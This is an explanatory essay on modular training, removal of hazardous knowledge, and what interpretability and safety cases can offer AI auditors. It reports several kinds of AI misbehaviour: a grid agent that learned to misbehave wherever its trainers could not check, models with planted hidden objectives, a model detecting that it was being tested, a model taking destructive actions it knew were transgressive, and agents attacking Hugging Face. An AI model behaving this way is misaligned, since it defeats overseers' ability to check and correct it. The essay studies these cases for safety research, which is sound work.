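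One of their experiments resembles a very small version of the goal module. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares that contained a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to reach the diamond. They could check which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see which squares they could check. When they simply penalized the agent each time they saw it reach a ghost, it learned to avoid ghosts on squares they could check and seek out nearby ghosts on squares they couldn't.

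The researchers built the routed agent with one expert network for each destination. When they could check the result, only the matching expert learned from the episode. Otherwise, the whole network learned as usual. After training, they used only the diamond expert. With checks on 5 per cent of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as many checks.

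The two experts differ from the 2022 team's proposal because each read the whole grid and proposed its own moves, so each had to learn most of the navigation for itself. A true goal module would use one shared navigation system. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach works only if the agent still behaves coherently after losing a part, which may not be true in general.

They tried to isolate hazardous knowledge in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Whenever the text contained one of 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" or "RNA", they routed the learning signal to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those units and trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair it. They then trained it for 20 more steps on two examples of the hazardous text to see whether the knowledge would return.

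| Text | Loss before removal | Increase just after removal | Increase after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.93 | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting the units initially hurt performance on ordinary text more than on hazardous biology, so the rest of the network must have relied on them heavily. The damage became selective only after the repair. Two examples are also a weak test of whether someone could restore the knowledge.

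Still, the method isolated more than the researchers had labelled. The hazardous text became harder to predict even when they excluded the 20 routed tokens. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California" to one entry in the running total that connects the layers, and words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with the same entry. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once some units are useful for a topic, they help to predict related text, which leaves less error for other units to learn from.

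### Making the rest of the network work alone

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage from removal with a method called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. The method treats three kinds of text differently.

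| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule prevents the dependence that caused trouble in the earlier experiment, because the main network regularly has to work without the reserved part. After the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, the model's loss on general knowledge was about what an ordinary model would reach with 5 per cent less compute. (The paper's introduction puts the penalty at 6 per cent.)

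They then retrained the masked model on a mixture of biology and other text. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to predict biology as well as an ordinary model. A model from which they had tried to erase biology after training needed only 13 million. A model that had never seen articles labelled as biology needed 85 million, and one that had also missed medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 92 million. The masked model may have needed so much biology text partly because it was slightly worse in general, since its recovery eventually matched that of a less thoroughly trained model that had not seen the biology articles.

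This method tolerates incomplete labels better than leaving out the biology articles does. In a smaller bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues tried to isolate Spanish but left 144 million tokens of it unlabelled. After they removed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. When they measured the learning signal without masks, Spanish text mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, as absorption would predict.

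### Removable modules at five billion parameters

Researchers have since extended this approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four small modules beside the feed-forward part of each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their main 800-million-parameter model, each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

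When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both make the prediction. Training always updates the module but updates the shared weights only half the time. On general text, training always updates the shared weights, and in a fifth of batches the model also switches on one module at random, so that the core works with or without it. After training, a developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 combinations from one model.

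Roland and colleagues measured the results by the fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Their most detailed figures come from a model with 26 million parameters, whose modules held four topics of children's stories.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
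| Separate models that never saw the removed topics | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Erasure after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The modules did almost exactly as well as separate models. But a score of 0.77 means the model still predicted the removed stories as well as an ordinary model would after 77 per cent of its training. Predicting a story about aliens depends mostly on knowing general English, which no one wanted to remove.

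The separation improved as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Performance on removed subjects fell further behind and became harder to restore, while performance on general text stayed close to normal. A single training run, using no more compute than an ordinary one, replaced the five that separate models would have required. However, Roland and colleagues ran the 2-billion and 5-billion models only once each, and a change in how they accumulated updates produced an unexpectedly high score on the kept subject at 5 billion. They tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens per subject.

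A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it and added a small adapter for each subject. Unlike the modules, the adapters interfered with each other when several were on. The modules also performed better when half the training data had no labels.

All these methods need someone to choose the subjects and label at least some examples. A LessWrong post, *Selective modularity: a research agenda*, proposes isolating a model's awareness of its own situation, which is much less tangible. During training, a model might stumble on a way to earn reward by manipulating its environment. If it lacked the concepts to understand what it had done, it might not learn a general tendency to seek control. But a useful assistant may need many of the same concepts. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap this much, it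 may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

### Rewarding separation without assigning subjects

Other researchers reward a network for having separate parts but let training determine what each part does. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the units into equal clusters before training and measure

C = Σ (weights within clusters)² / Σ (all weights)²

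Training then minimises the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets the weight given to separation. With one input and one hidden unit in each cluster, the first layer of the threaded copying network scores 1, while that of the tangled network scores 0.5, the chance level for two clusters. Ordinary training on colour photographs gave a score of about 0.6.

With the extra term, a one-layer transformer learned to do modular addition perfectly, and its clusters became completely separate. In image classifiers, the method also made the circuits for individual labels smaller, with ordinary networks needing about 61 per cent more parameters per circuit on average. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, with the same term. About 1 per cent of its correct predictions depended on all four clusters, compared with about 30 per cent in a normally fine-tuned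 copy. They reported no decrease in overall performance on the tasks they studied, and the extra term takes little computation.

It is less clear whether the clusters do different things. Golechha and colleagues reported that clusters in their image classifiers specialised in particular labels, such as "truck". But Roland and colleagues cite the same work as finding that circuits became smaller without specialising more by task. The added loss term only rewards strong weights inside clusters, so it doesn't directly encourage a cluster to match a task, let alone a human concept. Golechha and colleagues also did not test whether the separation would survive further training without that term.

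*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trains reinforcement learning agents with the kind of connection-length penalty the 2022 team suggested. It also adds methods for finding the resulting modules and working out what they do.

Weight-sparse transformers, which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, impose a much stricter limit. Training keeps only the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, so each unit has few connections. The researchers found circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, that were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method also doesn't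 gather knowledge of a chosen subject in one place where it could be removed.

### Why ordinary training might not get there

Bushnaq and colleagues had worried that the original prediction could fail because real tasks might not have good modular solutions. These experiments show that such solutions do exist for broad subjects such as virology, and that gradient descent can reach them with little downside. But each module may be no more modular inside than any other network.

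The experiments also suggest why ordinary training doesn't produce this separation by itself. Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared weights could learn from the four separated story topics.

| Shared weights learn from the separated topics | Ordinary stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

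When the shared weights could always learn, the model predicted everything better, but it kept so much knowledge of each removed topic that a little retraining restored almost all of it. Every topic had its own module throughout, but that wasn't enough to isolate its knowledge. Gradient descent also stored that knowledge in the shared weights, where other topics could use it, and this sharing lowered the loss.

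Cloud and colleagues saw something similar with handwritten digits. A network trained to encode only the digits 0 to 4 could also encode 5 to 9 quite accurately, because digits consist of similar strokes. To give each group its own half of the code, the researchers had to block the learning signal and penalise large activations. If the parts of the world have a lot in common, using the same parts of a network to represent them can help minimise its loss.

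Absorption is more favourable to the prediction, because it lets an existing division reinforce itself even on unlabelled text. Ordinary training may therefore be reasonably good at maintaining a division, even if it is bad at starting one. Larger models might also start some divisions unaided. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports modular organisation in six large models that had no such intervention. In GPT-2, a much weaker model, the same analysis found modular organisation only for language tasks, and the effect was at most about a tenth as strong. Those were also the only tasks GPT-2 performed above chance. This is evidence that modularity increases with ability, although the large models also differed in having had instruction training. Even where an analysis can detect modules, they may be far from separate enough to remove cleanly.

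A direct test would be to stop the routing partway through training and measure how much of the separation remained at the end. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction training or reinforcement learning would strengthen or erode their modules. Commercial models normally go through both before anyone uses them.

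## What decomposability would and would not give auditors

If a frontier model divided into weakly interacting parts, whether through ordinary training or because a developer trained it to, an auditor could test one part at a time and predict the whole model's behavior from the parts and their interfaces. This would make several of the auditor's jobs much easier, but it would still be hard to show that the model contains nothing dangerous.

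### Fewer interactions to check

Take a model with 100 parts, and let zᵢ be 1 if part i is switched on and 0 if it is off. On a fixed set of inputs, one can write any measure of the model's behaviour, such as its rate of harmful answers, as

F = a₀ + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

Each aᵢ is the effect of one part alone, each aᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having two parts on together, and so on up to the term for all 100 parts. If nothing limits the interactions, the formula has one term for every subset of the parts, or 2¹⁰⁰ terms (about 1.3 × 10³⁰). An auditor who tested a million subsets a second would need about 40 quadrillion years.

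If the parts interact only in pairs, 5,051 terms remain: the constant, 100 single effects and 4,950 pairs. One person spending an hour on each could measure them all in about two and a half working years. If each part also interacts with only six others, there are 300 pairs to check.

The saving depends on the missing terms being zero, or small enough that their sum doesn't matter. There are 161,700 ways to choose three parts out of 100. If every such trio added a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point to the rate of harmful answers, no test of a single trio would detect the effect, but together they would add 1.6 percentage points.

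Separate parts would also let the auditor reuse old test results. If an update changes five of the 100 parts, the auditor has to retest those five and the 485 pairs that include at least one of them. The results for the other 4,465 pairs can be kept. But fine-tuning normally adjusts weights throughout a model, so the developer would have to freeze the other 95 parts or show that they still work as before. Even a frozen part may need new tests if its retrained neighbours send it different signals.

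Removing a dangerous ability, as the experiments with routed and masked training did for virology and biology, would give the auditor a stronger claim than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still help when given a prompt that nobody has tried. If the developer has deleted the knowledge, the auditor can measure how much training it would take to restore it. Removal works less well for abilities that consist mostly of ordinary skills, because the model has to keep those skills.

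Finally, the auditor might know where to look for the model's goals. If one part held them, the auditor could compare that part before and after each stage of training. Emergent misalignment is tentative evidence that there may be something general to find, but locating a goal doesn't make it readable, and another part of the model might override it.

### Clearing every part

An auditor would have to clear every part of a model to establish that it has no hidden objective. Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and each clearance has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require each clearance to be 99.999 per cent reliable.

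How good the test must be depends on how common harmful parts are. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of harmful parts and never raises a false alarm.

| Share of parts that are harmful | Chance that a cleared part is harmless | Chance that all clearances are right, for about 1,000 cleared parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | About 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | About 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.999% | About 99% |

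The same test gives very different assurance in each row, and nobody knows which row describes a frontier model. An auditor who starts out confident that harmful parts are rare will stay confident mostly because of that assumption.

The errors may not be independent, either. If a single flaw in the auditor's tool causes all of them, they will occur together, and the chance that every clearance is right could be as high as 99.9 per cent. But shared errors make a combination of safeguards less reliable. Three safeguards that each miss a tenth of dangerous actions will all miss the same action only one time in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated, but one time in ten if they always fail together. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review on LessWrong, argues that agreement among the AI evaluators in existing evaluations may reflect shared assumptions, because they come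 largely from the same family as the model they judge.

These calculations also assume that the auditor has a complete list of parts. Readers of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) discussed this problem. One suggested that someone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that portion and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations covered only something like 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny pieces of a model that they addressed. Leaving out the rest can also make a model perform much worse, as happened when Bushnaq and colleagues ran their small language model with only the components rated as relevant.

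### What clean parts can still do

Parts that are harmless on their own can do harm together. An assistant might have one part that looks up medical records and another that writes helpful emails. Each works as intended, but together they might send a patient's diagnosis to a stranger. Testing the pair would reveal the problem. If the harm also requires a third part that misjudges whom to trust, an auditor who tests only pairs could miss it. A reader of Nanda's post raised the same doubt about a model that people understood almost completely, wondering what might emerge "from combining many things that individually make sense".

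A part's behaviour on test inputs may also be a poor predictor of its behaviour on other inputs. If the second of two numbers was larger in every test, a part that returns the larger number looks exactly like one that always returns the second. More testing helps, but slowly. If a part makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000. For a model that handles a million requests a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 daily failures, and the calculation assumes that users send the same mix of inputs as the auditor did.

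Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe two cases of this in language models in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but when they used a different set of sentences, the neuron responded to something else. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance. Nobody had shown that the neuron or the components were modules, so more cleanly separated parts might have behaved more consistently. But even a part that is separate from the rest of a network can respond unexpectedly to an unfamiliar input.

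The modules may also not match any human concept. The auditor could still measure how each one affects the model's output, but would have trouble deciding which ones to worry about. A search for "the deception module" could fail because deceiving someone draws on several ordinary modules. One might keep track of what another person believes, which an honest teacher also needs to do.

### Audits of deliberately misaligned models

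Developers already audit models that nobody has divided into parts. One way to test their methods is to deliberately train a misaligned model and see if an auditor can discover what is wrong with it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective. In one of the techniques used, which needed no access to the model's internals, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. A reader of Nanda's post thought that such techniques had looked very powerful, but worried that this was partly because nobody had trained the model hard to make its text reassuring, as companies do with commercial chatbots.

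In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Some of the agents had a new tool for reading the model's internal activity. The tool uses two copies of the model. The first describes a list of activations in ordinary language, and the second tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activations match the originals.

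Agents with the tool did better than agents with the baseline methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can help an auditor. But someone had planted the problem, so the auditors were looking for something that existed. We can't tell from this result how confident to be when an auditor finds nothing.

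The method also doesn't need a modular model, because it describes an activation as a whole instead of dividing the network into components. Its main weakness is that training rewards descriptions only for helping the second copy recover the activations, not directly for being true or understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

### Interpretability in system cards

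For the February 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.6, which reports what Anthropic learned from testing the model before release, the company experimented with three other ways of looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

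These tools can reveal things a model doesn't say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, during the same audit, their method found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a related experiment from the card, in which suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested changed its behaviour only modestly.

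In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability to explain bad behaviour that auditors had already seen. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reports that its analyses of the model's internals "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. This evidence helps distinguish a model that misunderstood the rules from one that knowingly broke them, though it doesn't show that the model has a separate part for knowing right from wrong.

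Anthropic emphasises behavioural evidence about Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and calls it the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 achieved the best score so far. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, following its risk report of the previous month.

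Outside auditors had a narrower task. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, studied whether Opus 5.5 would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to assess the model's alignment. It had ten business days of access through the interface that ordinary programs use to send requests to a model, and it tested the model on five tasks. This kind of access wouldn't let an auditor inspect a model's parts, even if they were neatly separated.

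### What a safety case asks for

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star" for OpenAI, which doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

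*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (The Indian Express) describes guidelines under which developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, contain the models in secure test environments (sandboxes), and monitor them for misaligned actions. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model.

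*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives more detail on the checks. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the team has to answer it. Any senior leader reviewing the case can then veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the argument. After a serious incident, researchers should use targeted ablations or repeated sampling to find out how training produced the behaviour. "Ablation" here probably means leaving out part of the training, such as one type of task, rather than part of the network.

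The safety case divides the safeguards into parts without assuming that the model is modular. It treats the model as something that may fail in unforeseen ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes this reasoning explicit. OpenAI wants several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. It concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face, which its own agents carried out, that sandboxes alone are not enough.

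| Method | What the auditor examines | Does it need a model with separable parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | The model's actions in simulated scenarios | No |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation as a whole | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features within a layer's activity | It needs features that are rarely active, though these can still interact heavily |
| Attribution graph | The features that lead to one answer | No, but tangled computations are harder to trace |
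| Suppressing a representation | The effect of one pattern of activity on behaviour | Partly, since a clean test requires that the change spare everything else |
| Safety case | Evidence about training, containment and monitoring | No |

Modularity could still make a safety case stronger. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a whole system will fail from the failure rates of its components and how they connect. A developer of a truly decomposable model could try the same approach, and would have a better answer to the problem of emergent complexity.

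So far, outside assessors are testing claims about the whole model. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Confirming all four would be reassuring even if nobody knew where in the network subversion would originate.

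Another of the four, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms, saying the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. For now, an auditor's access and independence may matter more than the model's modularity.

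### The dispute over reverse engineering

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's mechanisms in detail, is worth pursuing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it would let developers systematically block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include Bushnaq, Michaud and Nanda, surveyed what the field still had to solve.

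Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a philosophical reason to expect success. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If so, a proposed explanation can be objectively more or less faithful to a particular model, and researchers can look for evidence that would prove the explanation wrong. Assuming that such explanations exist is weaker than assuming modularity. A network could have a perfectly faithful explanation in which every part depends on every other, but an auditor would find that explanation much harder to use than a modular one.

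Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field rests on a mistake. They describe AI models as complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. In their view, it is only an assumption that a model's reasoning consists of specific processes humans could understand.

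The comparison works best as an argument against studying individual neurons. Storms and fronts lie between molecules and the weather in scale, and organs lie between cells and animals. Organs were among Wentworth's original examples of modules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from higher-level patterns of activity spread across many neurons, which would be a natural way to find organ-like parts if models had them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether models have parts of a useful size, and partly about whether to look for them from the bottom up.

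Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that nobody could compress a one-terabyte model into an explanation short enough to understand, such as a paragraph of about a kilobyte, which would be a billion times smaller. Modularity would help, because a person could read the explanation one part at a time. With 1,000 parts and a kilobyte for each, the whole explanation would be a megabyte, roughly the length of two novels. But that is still only a millionth of the model's size, and they point out that the lost detail probably includes the unusual cases where risks often arise. Dividing a model into modules doesn't solve that problem unless each module is also simple.

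Their remaining argument is that the field's work has been almost worthless in practice. Besides the BERT and Chinchilla results, they cite sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind gave the method lower priority in March 2025. Anthropic's audits in 2026 weaken the claim that looking inside models has no practical use. The audits are weaker evidence for the value of detailed reverse engineering, since an auditor can read a description of a model's activity without knowing which mechanisms produced the activity.

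Nanda's position lies between the two. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he accepts that a deceptive model could say whatever its auditors want to hear, but objects that people then hold behavioural tests to a standard interpretability can't meet either. Superposition and the errors of current tools prevent very confident conclusions even when the model isn't deceptive. He doubts that any current approach will provide highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, by which he means roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He therefore wants to use interpretability as one imperfect defence among several, valuable because its errors may differ from those of the others.

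To clear a model part by part, auditors must judge every part correctly, whereas only one of several layered safeguards has to work, which helps as long as they don't all fail together. A model's internals are a promising source of independent evidence, whether or not they are modular.

Nanda has since moved further from complete reverse engineering. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises Nanda as thinking the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes, simple tools that detect whether a particular property is present in a model's activations. In December 2025, he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team was giving up on complete understanding in favour of work it could test on current models. One reason was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet detected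 that it was being tested, where pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction worked better than more complex methods.

Supporters of reverse engineering have also continued their work. In 2026, after Nanda changed course, Bushnaq and colleagues published their decomposition of a whole small language model. It left much of the model's skill unexplained, so it doesn't refute Nanda's doubts about reliability. But he had made an exception for major changes in how developers train language models, and said it was hard to predict what those might make possible. Training a model to have separable parts would be such a change. Auditors would then examine a network built for inspection, as aircraft are, instead of trying to recover parts from a network that wasn't designed to have them.
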